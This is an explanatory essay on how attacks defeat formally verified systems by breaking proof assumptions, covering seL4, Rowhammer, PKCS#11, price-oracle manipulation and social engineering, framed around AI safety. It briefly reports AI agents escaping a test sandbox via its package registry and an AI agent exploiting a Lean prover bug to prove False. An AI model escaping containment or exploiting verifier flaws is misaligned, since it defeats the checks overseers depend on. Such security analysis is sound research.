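# Physical knowledge and knowledge of incentives in attacks on verified systems

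## What a verified system assumes, and how an attack escapes the proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has some property its designers want, such as that one program can never read another program's memory. Engineers have applied it to operating system kernels, compilers, web encryption and messaging software.

Attackers still break verified systems, because a proof covers only a mathematical description of a system and depends on assumptions about the hardware, the surroundings and the attacker, any of which can be false. Some of these attacks took physical knowledge, meaning knowledge of how hardware behaves beyond what its interface specifies. In Rowhammer, the standard example, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the rows beside it. Other attacks took knowledge of incentives, a broad term that covers both what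 an action earns under a system's rules and what particular people believe, overlook or will agree to. A trader uses knowledge of the rules when briefly distorting a market price to get an oversized loan from an automated lender, and a caller uses knowledge of people when persuading a helpdesk clerk to reset somebody's password.

The difference between physical knowledge and knowledge of incentives matters in AI safety because an AI system might be unable to carry out some of these attacks if its developers had barred it from modelling human minds. Which attacks those are depends on what an attack on a verified system has to break.

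### From specification to machine

Verification starts with a specification, a statement in a formal language of what the system must do. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) illustrates this with the integer square root. The root of n is the whole number r for which r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². This definition fixes the answer for every n (for 10 it is 3) but lets the programmer compute it by any method.

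Engineers then need a model, which is a mathematical description of the states the system can be in and the steps between them. The proof shows that every behaviour of the model meets the specification. A test covers only one run, and any sizeable system has far more possible runs than anyone can try.

A finite proof usually covers every possible run by means of an invariant. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe this as a property that holds in every initial state, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. Each of these conditions concerns one state or one step, so the engineer can establish it from the code without following any run. Induction on the number of steps then extends the result to runs of any length. A program called a prover or proof assistant checks the whole argument. Here, a verified model is one about which somebody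 has proved a security property in this way.

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Böhme (2024) reports in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of code and the proof has 200,000.

Somebody still has to judge, outside the mathematics, that the real device behaves as the model does. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, define a proof as a sound, mechanised deduction about a formal model, and they count even a model of the processor's own instruction set as an idealisation. More recent projects have the same gap. In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025), the proof covers a model of UniSUF, a scheme for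 sending software updates to vehicles. The model excludes implementation errors and compromised components, so the assurance doesn't carry over automatically to a real vehicle. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can repair real software and prove the repairs correct, depends on two such judgements, that the axioms are sound and that the patch that runs matches the patch the prover checked. The researchers examined both by running the code, by fuzzing it (feeding it masses of generated inputs) and by adversarial audit, which provide good evidence but not proof.

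### What seL4 takes for granted

The seL4 developers publish their assumptions, which makes the kernel a convenient specimen. Their list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, has seven entries.

The first is assembly code, which programmers write instruction by instruction for a particular processor. The version of the kernel for ARM chips has about 340 lines of it, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for accessing hardware directly. The developers assume these lines are correct, so the proof doesn't rule out bugs in them.

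They also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it behaves as the formal model predicts, and that it runs within its operating conditions. This excludes faulty chips, cosmic rays that flip a bit in memory, and attackers who flip one on purpose.

A separate entry covers hardware management. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches and recent address translations in the translation lookaside buffer, and the kernel has to manage both. The proof leaves them out, assuming that the assembly code manages them correctly and that they don't change what the kernel does. If the kernel acted on stale cached data, the theorem would offer no protection.

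The proof also assumes that the boot code works correctly. These roughly 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into its starting state, and the proof covers only what happens afterwards. If an attacker corrupts the boot process, the theorem does not apply to the resulting kernel.

The entry on virtual memory is subtler. Virtual memory is the hardware mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory, and the developers verified its use for keeping programs away from each other and from the kernel. But the same mechanism can also affect how the kernel reads and writes its own memory. To rule out problems from this, the developers identified conditions on the kernel's behaviour and proved that the kernel meets them. No machine check can establish whether those conditions are complete, and the developers openly ask readers to trust them on this.

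Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A misdirected device could overwrite the kernel, so the proof assumes that such devices are absent or work correctly. In practice, anyone who wants the proof to hold for a system with such devices has to verify their drivers too.

The last entry concerns side channels, which are unintended routes, such as running time, by which a system reveals secrets. It applies only to the proof of confidentiality. The developers assume that their model captures every channel through which information can travel, but they state that they know this is untrue. Their proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program can work out a secret by timing its own memory accesses without contradicting the proof.

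The list of assumptions can shrink. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so the developers no longer have to trust the compiler. They think further proof could in principle remove all seven specific entries, though some basic assumptions about the physical world would always remain. The list may also not match the system somebody installs, because a product can run on seL4 without using the fully verified configuration. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes one such access-control system, and one of its stated assumptions concerns its version of the kernel, which includes unverified start-up code and device drivers.

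### Three kinds of assumption

Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by who, if anyone, can make them true.

Environmental assumptions are conditions that the people who deploy a system can create. The proof that seL4 controls the flow of information between programs requires them to turn off the kernel's delivery of device interrupts, so drivers must poll their devices for events. If interrupts are left on, the theorem no longer applies, even for a user who cares only about memory and not about leaks through interrupts.

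Attack-model expectations concern what the attacker can do or observe, which the system can't control. They can be implicit in the model rather than listed. Khakpour and colleagues proved that programs on a certain ARM architecture stay isolated from one another, using a model that records each instruction's effects on registers, memory and some other processor state. An attacker in that model can't measure time, so anyone who relies on the theorem has to expect that a real attacker can't either. Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in this, because a researcher can complete a difficult proof by taking abilities away from the attacker.

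Domain hypotheses are assumptions about things the system can't control, for example that memory cells change only when written. Rowhammer attacks violate this assumption on many machines.

The scheme fits the seL4 list fairly well, with some exceptions. DMA is mostly environmental, because an owner can choose the devices and verify the drivers. The absence of a clock is an attack-model expectation. Correct hardware is a domain hypothesis, although the owner has some control over whether a chip runs at the right temperature and voltage until an attacker controls the power supply. The assembly code fits none of the categories, because it is a part of the kernel that has not been proved correct.

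A proof that removes some assumptions can also introduce others. Murray, Tiwari, Ernst and Naumann (2023), in *Assume but Verify*, apply the scheme to Verdeca, a tool for proving that C programs release no more information than a stated policy allows. Their attacker can observe running time, memory access patterns and which way the program branches, so their proof covers much of what seL4's leaves out. But it requires new domain hypotheses, including that the operating system's scheduler leaks nothing and that the program is insulated from the processor's speculative execution, which the Spectre attacks exploit. They also add a category for the verification method itself, called meta-assumptions. These are that the tool implements their logic faithfully and that the automated solver it calls has no bug that affects their proofs.

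None of these categories determines what an attacker must know. A domain hypothesis, for example, might concern memory chips or the price of a currency.

### Why the theorem survives the attack

A theorem about a verified system has the form

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → P

where P is the security property and the A's are the assumptions. Count "the machine behaves as the model does" among them. Suppose an attack makes P false on a real machine. Then at least one of the A's must be false there as well. The arrow is untouched.

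An attack can therefore defeat a verified system without refuting its proof. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot distinguish deductive statements, which follow with certainty from axioms, from inductive statements, which generalise from observation and can always turn out wrong. Pythagoras' theorem is deductive, so no measurement of a triangular field could overturn it, although measurements could show that Euclid's geometry describes the field poorly. "The model satisfies the property" is also deductive, but "this server is secure" is inductive and cannot be proved. Someone who flips a bit in a verified kernel's memory has learned something about memory chips but has not disproved the theorem.

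Here, an escape is a successful attack on a verified system that makes one of the proof's stated or unstated assumptions false. This is narrower than the everyday meaning in computer security. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. As Kang and Kim point out, that environment had been tested but not proved safe. The breach was therefore an escape in the ordinary sense but not in the sense used here.

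Jaeger and Hardin write that, against a properly proven system, "any attack has to contradict at least one of the hypotheses". They recommend this as a heuristic for people who want to attack such systems.

One of their examples is a flaw in PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Such a device is designed never to disclose a key unencrypted, but it will export a key in encrypted form for another device to import, and it will decrypt ordinary messages. In a model that treats exported keys and encrypted messages as different types of object, one can prove that no sequence of calls discloses a sensitive key. The device itself cannot tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore ask it to export key K encrypted under key W, then ask it to decrypt the result with W as if it were a message, and the device returns K. This two-call attack violates the proof's assumption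 that nobody will pass an object of the wrong type. It requires no knowledge of physics or insight into people, only noticing that the device lacks a distinction the model makes, so any division of attacks into physical ones and ones about incentives must leave room for cases like this.

The same authors describe another easily overlooked assumption, which they call closure. If every operation of a program preserves an invariant, the invariant holds for good, provided that nothing else can change the program's state. Another application editing the same file would violate this assumption, and so would somebody jamming the signals in a circuit.

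Herley and van Oorschot argue that a formal guarantee is valuable to defenders because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". An auditor can examine a short list of assumptions instead of reading thousands of lines of code. Their example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for two parties to agree on a secret over a public line. Its security depends on a small set of well-understood assumptions. When reports appeared that the US National Security Agency had compromised it, Adrian and colleagues could work backwards from those assumptions to where the weakness might lie.

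Bognar and colleagues, whose work Böhme summarises, examined two designs for protecting a sensitive program from the rest of a small embedded device, both with formal proofs of security. They identified nine assumptions, such as that a certain bus carries a full memory address, and showed how an attacker could exploit each one. This supports the idea that the assumptions are the place to look for weaknesses, but it also shows that a proof can leave a great deal of doubt about a system's security even when it confines that doubt to the assumptions.

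The bigger weakness in Herley and van Oorschot's argument is that the auditor needs a complete list of the assumptions, because no one can doubt an assumption they haven't noticed. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. The ARM model behind the isolation proof is about 7,000 lines long, and some of its assumptions become apparent only on a close reading. Even seL4's developers, who are unusually careful, had left out of their hardware model a piece of processor state that two programs could use to signal to each other.

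### When the proof is wrong

Jaeger and Hardin's claim holds only if the specification is consistent and expresses the security properties correctly, the implementation complies with the specification, and the tool is trustworthy.

A proof about a system assumes that its specification is consistent. If the specification says that a variable v equals both 0 and 1, any claim about the system can be proved, because anything follows from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin show that in B, a formal method widely used in industry, most tools will report such a specification as 100% proven. B does catch the mistake when a programmer tries to supply a value for v, but some levels of security certification require only a formal specification, not a formal implementation, so the mistake could survive there. The logic itself can also have faults. When researchers rebuilt B's logic inside another prover,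 they found that three seemingly trivial "theorems" did not follow from its rules. Tool builders had been using them, in effect, as extra axioms. As far as the researchers could tell, this caused no contradiction.

Provers have bugs too, and recent ones are serious. Kang and Kim report that version 4.32.1 of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, fixed a soundness bug in its kernel, the component that accepts or rejects proofs. An OpenAI model had helped find the bug. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues found through adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two separate proofs of "False", from which one can prove that any system is safe.

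An attacker can benefit from a faulty proof without contradicting any hypothesis about chips, surroundings or people. All the A's can be true while P is false, because nobody proved that the A's imply P. Jaeger and Hardin's claim therefore fails for errors in the proof, as their own conditions allow. Adding "the prover is sound" to the hypotheses would rescue it. The seL4 developers acknowledge that assumption, along with the consistency of the logic they use, but they list both separately from the main seven as a different kind of assumption. This separation seems right, because whether a prover is sound is a mathematical question about a program, and an attacker can't change the answer. A system with a faulty proof was never verified, so a successful attack on it doesn't count as escaping a proof.

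Herley and van Oorschot's point holds up better, since doubt about a prover is fairly concentrated, and one repair to a kernel benefits every proof it checks. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about the seven assumptions, which they consider much more likely to cause problems. Their prover is Isabelle/HOL, which is designed to keep the trusted core small, and the Lean bugs are little direct evidence about it. Still, AI testers found several soundness bugs in a respected kernel, which makes the advice a bit less reassuring than it was.

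### When the specification leaves something out

An attack can also succeed when all of a proof's assumptions hold, if the proof doesn't cover the property under attack. Jaeger and Hardin describe a login manager with an operation that lists the user accounts. The specification requires the list to contain every account exactly once but doesn't specify the order. A malicious developer makes the program sort the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a certain guess, and in descending order otherwise. By changing the guess and calling the operation again, the developer can quickly narrow down the password. The program still meets its specification, every proof is valid, and the hardware works as it should, but none of the proofs covered confidentiality.

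Sometimes nobody could reasonably have listed the missing property in advance. Böhme cites Nakamoto's consensus protocol, which computers in a network use to agree on a shared record. Researchers proved that it guarantees safety and liveness, which mean roughly that nothing bad happens and that something good eventually does. The proof did not cover participants who vote twice or an attacker who splits the network in two, so researchers later had to define further properties for those cases.

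Here the specification is in doubt rather than the assumptions, so an auditor following Herley and van Oorschot's advice should also ask first whether P is the right property, before examining the A's. The line between a missing property and a false assumption is blurry, however. Böhme treats Spectre as revealing a property that seL4's specification lacked, while the seL4 developers treat timing as something their assumptions exclude. Both descriptions are accurate. A reasonable rule is to look at what the model contains. If it gives the attacker a fixed set of observations and the real attacker has more, an attack-model expectation has failed and the attack is an escape. The login manager's specification describes no observer, so it contained no such expectation that could fail.

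The same blur affects programs that handle money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital assets and pay them out by fixed rules, and usually anyone may call it. A contract that lends against collateral needs the collateral's current value, so it reads a price from a price oracle, which may be a feed from outside the blockchain or the current exchange rate in another contract where people trade. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is undone, so the lender risks very little and someone with almost no money can borrow a very large sum.

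Suppose engineers prove that a lending contract never lends more than 75% of the collateral's value at the oracle's price. An attacker pushes up that price, borrows against the inflated collateral and never repays. The theorem remains true. If the engineers had written "market value" in the specification instead, their proof would have needed a domain hypothesis that the oracle's price tracks the market, and the attacker would have made that hypothesis false. The attack is the same in both cases, and no lender would put money into the contract without believing the hypothesis, so it makes more sense to treat it as an assumption of both proofs and call the attack an escape.

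## How to tell physical knowledge from knowledge of incentives

How to classify an escape depends on what an analyst would have had to know before the attack to write down the assumption the escape broke. An undocumented fact about the hardware counts as physical knowledge, and a fact about payoffs or people counts as knowledge of incentives.

For this test, the assumption has to be specific enough to check, such as "this chip still compares two numbers correctly at 95 °C". "The hardware works correctly" is too general. Someone who knows nothing about hardware could write it, and although every hardware attack violates it, it doesn't help anyone find one.

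The answer can also differ between three steps in foreseeing an attack. Discovery is seeing that an assumption can fail, construction is building an attack from the failure, and prediction is expecting someone to carry it out. An engineer might discover that a lock opens at −40 °C, not know how to make it that cold in the street, and correctly doubt that any burglar would try.

### One payment terminal, attacked three ways

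Suppose a shop near a border sells small gold coins for 300 euros each and also accepts the neighbouring country's currency, the crown. Its self-service payment terminal runs verified software. According to the theorem, the terminal releases a coin only after charging the customer's card the full price at the current exchange rate, or after a shop assistant enters an override code. The code is for days when the connection to the bank is down.

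Suppose a thief blows hot air at the terminal until its chip overheats. An analyst needs no physics to write down "the chip stays below 85 °C", because the chip's data sheet gives that limit. But the data sheet doesn't cover what happens at 95 °C. Heat can slow a chip's circuits, and if the clock ticks before a comparison has settled, the chip may carry on with a wrong answer, such as "the customer has paid". If the chip simply stopped, the shop would only lose a sale. Discovery therefore takes physical knowledge, because only an analyst who knows that heat can cause wrong answers can see that the temperature limit matters for security. Construction takes much more, because the thief needs a temperature at which the comparison fails while the rest of the program still runs. Prediction takes little physics, because it depends on whether a few coins are worth the price of the equipment and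 the risk of being noticed during an hour at the till.

The attack on the exchange rate is quite different. The terminal takes its rate from a small online exchange where a crown normally costs a tenth of a euro, which makes a coin 3,000 crowns. Someone who buys enough crowns there at once can double their price for a minute. The terminal then charges only 1,500 crowns for a coin, or 150 euros at the normal rate. Suppose the attacker loses 2,000 euros by buying crowns dear and selling them back cheap. If the coins resell at 300 euros, the profit on n coins is

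150n − 2,000 euros.

The attack is profitable from the fourteenth coin onwards, and forty coins earn 4,000 euros. To discover the weakness, an analyst has to know how the exchange sets its price and who may trade there. Constructing the attack means doing the sums above. Predicting it takes mostly the same sums, since anyone with enough money to start can make the profit.

Finally, a caller tells the shop assistant that he works for the bank, that the connection is down, and that the customer at the till has already paid. The assistant types in the code. An analyst can get partway to discovering this attack from the manual, which shows that the terminal relies on a person. Someone who assumed the worst of every component, including the assistant, would flag the code without looking further. But the analyst has to know something about people to see that an honest, trained assistant will break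 the rule for a stranger. Constructing the attack takes more of this knowledge, because the caller has to pick a busy Saturday, a new employee and a bored tone of voice. Predicting the attack depends only partly on knowledge of people. A call costs almost nothing and a coin is worth 300 euros, so the attack could pay even if one call in several hundred works, but estimating how often it works requires knowing how shop assistants behave.

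### Why payoffs and psychology need separate names

The last two attacks both depend on incentives in the broad sense, but they require different kinds of knowledge. Payoff knowledge is knowledge of what an action earns under a system's rules and prices, regardless of who takes it. Two analysts with the same rules and prices will calculate the same profit from distorting the exchange rate. Psychological knowledge is knowledge of what particular people believe, trust, overlook or can be talked into. An assistant's trust in a caller, for example, does not appear in any list of rules and prices. An AI system that could not model human minds might still be able to calculate the profit from distorting the exchange rate.

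Payoffs go a surprisingly long way towards prediction. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for a financially motivated attack as

E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, failures included, and C is the cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. Many attacks that work perfectly well fail this condition. Stolen bank passwords, for example, sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", a person who accepts a reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly, and each mule is good for only one or two. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) has a homelier example. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the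 names are worth.

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, derives more detailed predictions from costs. The model assumes little about attackers' psychology except that they prefer to avoid unnecessary work. Because developing an exploit has a large fixed cost, it predicts that mass attackers will exploit only one vulnerability per software version, mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to attack, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data from a large set of observed attacks supported these predictions.

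The calculation gets harder when the gain depends on who gives in. Herley considers an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts, in a population where only one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim. The attacker must find a visible feature that is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everybody else. To learn what that feature is, he needs a large collection of victims, which is what he was trying to find. Someone who had telephoned a thousand shops would have a success rate to put into the formula, without knowing why assistants give in. That rate, which can only be learned by making the calls, is still crude knowledge of what people can be talked into.

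Attackers also have motives other than money. Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2014) reprints attacker profiles that Microsoft staff based on FBI data. The motives in them are curiosity, fame, personal gain and national interest. One of the fictional attackers, a computer technician, repeatedly knocks her local library offline to contest a late-return fine of 25 cents, which a profit calculation would not have predicted.

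### Escapes that needed neither

Suppose the proof about the terminal treats prices as ordinary whole numbers, while the real program stores them in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 65,535. A customer orders 22 gold coins for 66,000 crowns. The total wraps round past the maximum, and the terminal charges 66,000 − 65,536 = 464 crowns. The manual gives the size of the chip's numbers, so the analyst can discover and construct the attack with arithmetic, without physical knowledge or any knowledge of markets or shop assistants. Only prediction involves payoffs, and it is easy here because the customer gets 22 gold coins for about 46 euros.

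An escape belongs in a separate class if finding and constructing it required neither physical knowledge nor knowledge of incentives. This class includes arithmetic errors, coding mistakes in unverified parts, and mismatches between a model and the program it describes. It also includes the attack on key-storage devices through PKCS#11, which relies on the device failing to distinguish two types of object.

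The class includes some cases that look physical. In November 2012 the seL4 team finished their information-flow proof, which had taken 3.5 person-years. They warned that it might miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads, for instance if somebody moved seL4 to a new chip and forgot to clear some extra registers. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month of this warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the platform the team had verified. The processor uses a piece of state to coordinate access to memory, and programs can reach it with two ordinary instructions. The hardware model omitted this state, and the kernel wasn't clearing it. This was a fact about a processor, but it concerned the documented instruction set, so finding it required no knowledge of voltage or heat. Murray and van Oorschot think a manual audit of an existing model of that instruction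 set might well have found the channel.

Böhme lists three ways to get past a proof: violating an assumption, exploiting a flaw at a lower level of abstraction, and exploiting a flaw that the model leaves out. The lower level includes more than physics. The 16-bit number, for example, is at a lower level than the whole numbers in the proof, and the programmer can look it up.

If most escapes fall into this class, the division between chips and people is less interesting than it looks. Anderson surveyed fraud against retail banking systems in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* and found that the designers had been worrying about the wrong threats. Most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, not from codebreaking or other technical attacks. These proportions can't be applied to formally verified systems, because the survey didn't cover them and "management failures" could include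 many cases involving psychology. Verification should remove many but not all of the coding errors. *SoK* (2024), an earlier version of Böhme's paper, cites a bug in a formally verified helper function that escaped notice because of an invalid axiom.

### Whether to model the attacker at all

Some security researchers think analysts shouldn't ask what attackers know or want. In *Do not model the attacker*, Meier (2011) identifies attacker modelling as a major obstacle to finding attacks on security protocols. People keep discovering attacks on protocols that others have verified. The usual model is the Dolev–Yao attacker, who can read, block and forge any message on a network but can't break the encryption. Meier holds that every modelled attacker has the same problem, because a verification tool would have to account for everything an attacker could do. He wants the analyst to supply the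 actions and the tool to show how they affect the protocol. Developers then get a proof with an explicit list of the actions it considered, which helps them judge whether the protocol suits their application. When the surroundings change, the analyst can adapt the proof without changing the tool.

The published discussion of Meier's talk, *Do not model the attacker (transcript of discussion)* (2011), opens with an objection from Tuomas Aura. He said the assumptions belong inside the tool, because people use such tools repeatedly and want them to get things right automatically most of the time. Meier's method also records what the analyst knows without adding to it. An analyst who used it on the payment terminal would find the overheating attack only after thinking to list "someone heats the chip".

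Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, has the more practical complaint that people are bad at imagining other people. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, a 2016 post on the blog Shostack + Friends, he cites President Obama's admission that tribal division in Libya was greater than American analysts had expected. If a multi-billion-dollar intelligence service can misread a whole society that isn't even hiding, a software developer has little hope of thinking like a foreign military hacking unit. One developer at Microsoft told him so. Shostack advises people to start from what they are building, while still paying attention to what real attackers do. In his book he warns that many projects have failed while trying to build attacker models, and that doing it properly might mean finding several attackers of each type and persuading them to be interviewed.

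The opposing view is that an analyst who ignores attackers won't know where to look. Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) says that engineers think about how to make things work, while security requires thinking about how to make them fail. Without an attacker's perspective, he writes, "you'll never notice most security problems". His example is a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving the attendant only her last name. Most customers would be pleased with the service, but someone with the security mindset would wonder whether they could take another person's car the same way. *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, a chapter of Schneier's book *Secrets and Lies*, adds that people who don't know the real threats can't choose countermeasures.

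Formal work offers some support for this. *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019) points out that a guarantee holds only against attackers no stronger than the one in the model, and that designers can promise very little against an attacker who is too capable, so they have to choose a realistic and relevant one. Being too pessimistic can also cause problems. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) cites Bond and Clulow's concern that unrealistic assumptions lead to protocols that are over-engineered and impractical to deploy.

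Part of this dispute is about words, because "modelling the attacker" can mean describing what an attacker can do, what would count as success, or the attacker's thoughts and motives. Meier objects to building the attacker's abilities into a tool, although his list of actions is arguably also an attacker model, but a visible one. Shostack objects to guessing the attacker's thoughts and motives. Neither objection applies to a goal in the formal sense. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) defines an attacker model as a triple (P, (Qᵢ), φ), where P is the invulnerable part of the system, the Qs are the vulnerable parts, and φ is a property that the system has as long as nobody attacks it. The attacker's goal is to make the system violate φ. For the terminal, φ could be "no coin comes out unless somebody has paid", and a theft violates it whether the thief wants money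 or has a grudge against the shop.

This is also how a worst-case attacker works. Such an attacker has no stated goal and is assumed to do anything the interface allows. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, gives a good reason to assume one. A program that reads a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but a person who understands the program may go straight to it. The danger comes from something selecting for the bad inputs, and the defender doesn't need to know why it does.

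The dialogue calls adversarial reasoning mandatory, but it recommends doubting assumptions before imagining enemies, and removing an assumption wherever possible. A website that stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly unscramble, depends much less on keeping the password file secret. The coin shop could abolish the override code, and then it wouldn't have to judge whether its assistants are gullible. It could also stop accepting crowns. But both changes would lose it sales, and it can't abolish the chip.

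Which side is right depends on what "secure" means. Murray and van Oorschot give three possible definitions: that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, that it withstands all possible attacks, or that it withstands every attack feasible for an attacker with specified powers. Proofs use the third definition, so attackers' motives don't affect whether the theorem is true. For a verified kernel in a high-assurance setting, where one determined attacker may try everything, it makes sense to ignore motives and check every assumption. Herley agrees that defending against all attacks suits such settings, but he thinks it is hopeless for two billion internet users, who vastly outnumber the criminals and can't take every precaution. Those users need to know which attacks will actually happen, and that depends on what attackers gain.

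The case for modelling attackers is strongest for predicting attacks and deciding which assumptions to check first. It is weakest for discovering assumptions, unless they are about money or people. An analyst who follows Shostack and starts from the software will find the temperature limit, the exchange-rate feed and the override code, but won't learn from the software that a stranger can persuade someone over the telephone to enter the code.

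### The trouble with hindsight

The sorting test depends on what an analyst needed to know before an attack, but whoever applies it has usually read about the attack already. Murray and van Oorschot give an example that shows how much this hindsight matters. A short piece of code reads item i of a list only if i is less than the list's length. One might claim that running it can disturb only the parts of the processor's cache that could hold the program's own variables, and a proof about a reasonable model would have supported the claim. They write that making this claim would be unwise as of 3 January 2018, because the Spectre attack had shown that many processors start reading before they have finished checking i, and so disturb other parts of the cache.

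The assumption that a read the program forbids leaves no trace is easy to question in hindsight, but *SoK* notes that Spectre came five years after the proof about information flow in seL4. The seL4 team had excluded timing channels in general terms, which is much easier than naming the processor feature that would cause the trouble. Murray and van Oorschot add that some other exotic feature may have to go into the models next year.

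Hindsight can also change how we classify a case. Once a manufacturer documents a quirk in its chips, the quirk becomes part of the published interface, and an attack that took physical insight starts to look like one the defenders could have prevented by reading the manual. The test should therefore use the manual as it stood the day before the attack. Dated documents also help. For example, the seL4 team's warning about uncleared registers is unusually good evidence of foresight because they wrote it before Lyons found the channel, even if they expected the problem on a different chip.

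This problem is at least as bad for economic attacks. Calculating the profit on the gold coins takes one multiplication and one subtraction, and it looks trivial once somebody has pointed out which numbers to use.

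## Rowhammer and deliberately induced faults

The discovery of Rowhammer is unusually easy to separate from the construction of an attack, because different people did each and both groups wrote down what they knew. Researchers who studied the reliability of memory chips published their findings on the effect in June 2014. In March 2015, two security researchers used it to build an attack that takes over a computer.

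### How hammering flips a bit

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in the tiny capacitor of a memory cell. The cells sit in a grid, and all the cells in a row share a control wire, the wordline. To read any cell, the hardware must raise the voltage on its wordline, which connects the whole row to a buffer. This drains the cells, and the buffer immediately writes the charge back. Engineers call this operation activating the row. Rows that share a buffer form a bank, and the hardware must close one row of a bank before it can activate another.

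Capacitors leak, so a cell left alone loses its charge within a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the memory controller refreshes every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds, by reading it and restoring the charge. The memory works as long as every cell keeps enough charge until its next refresh.

Berger and Naseredini explain in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* how a program can use up that margin. Each activation of a row makes the voltage on its wordline fluctuate, which makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. One activation is harmless, but if a program activates the same row hundreds of thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the hardware misreads it. The next refresh then restores the wrong value, leaving a flipped bit in a row that the program never wrote to or even addressed.

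Rowhammer breaks the assumption that accessing one memory location leaves all the others unchanged. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) divides this assumption into two rules: a read should change nothing, and a write should change only the address it writes to. Nearly all reasoning about software relies on both rules, including the seL4 proof, which relies on them through its hardware assumption.

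### A reliability laboratory finds the effect

The 2014 discovery came out of research on shrinking memory cells. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that his group had been doing this research since late 2010 and had built a platform to test for faults such as cells losing their data too early. The group already knew that reading flash memory can disturb nearby cells, and wanted to know how common this was in DRAM. His account of the discovery doesn't describe any attempt to guess what an attacker might want.

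Kim and colleagues connected memory modules to eight programmable circuit boards in a heat chamber, usually at 50 °C. The boards let them control exactly when each row opened and closed. In the main test, they filled a module with a known pattern and activated each row in turn about 2.3 million times, once every 55 nanoseconds. They then read the module back to see which cells had changed.

Of the 129 DRAM modules tested, from three manufacturers, 110 had errors, including all those made in 2012 and 2013. The lowest number of row activations that caused an error was 139,000, which takes less than 8 milliseconds at 55 nanoseconds each. Memory is normally refreshed every 64 milliseconds, so a program has about eight times as long as it needs.

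They also wrote a program that flipped bits on Intel and AMD machines without special privileges. It repeatedly reads two addresses in different rows of the same bank, clearing both from the processor's cache each time so that the next reads must go to the memory chips. In a module full of zeros, it flipped 11,404 bits on one Intel processor and 47 on the AMD processor, which accessed memory about half as fast.

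A second program read only one address and flipped no bits. The memory controller left the row open and served every read from the row buffer, so the wordline hardly ever switched. The comparison showed that opening and closing rows causes the bit flips, and designing it required knowing how a row buffer works.

Under the test for classifying escapes, this is physical knowledge. The assumption is something like "a row can open 139,000 times between refreshes without disturbing its neighbours", and no manual gave such a limit. The DDR3 memory standard guaranteed that a cell would hold its value for at least 64 milliseconds, so an analyst who relied on the documentation would have wrongly believed that the assumption held. Some manufacturers already knew about the problem. Kim and colleagues note that Intel had filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012, the earliest of which became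 public while their paper was under review.

The researchers wrote that a malicious program could use the errors to break memory protection and perhaps take control of the system, but they left the attack for future research because their main aim was to understand and prevent the errors. According to Mutlu, one conference rejected the paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next one voted against it.

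### Aiming the flips at page tables

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) tested 29 laptops and saw bit flips on 15, though they warn that the sample is too small to be representative. They then built two attacks that use such flips.

The first attack was on Native Client, a sandbox that ran untrusted machine code after a validator had checked that every instruction was safe. The check is only useful if the code doesn't change afterwards. The attack program filled 250 megabytes with permitted instructions, hammered random addresses, and read its own code back to see what had changed. It could exploit 13% of the possible bit flips. One of these makes a jump instruction take its destination from a register the sandbox doesn't restrict, so the program can jump anywhere.

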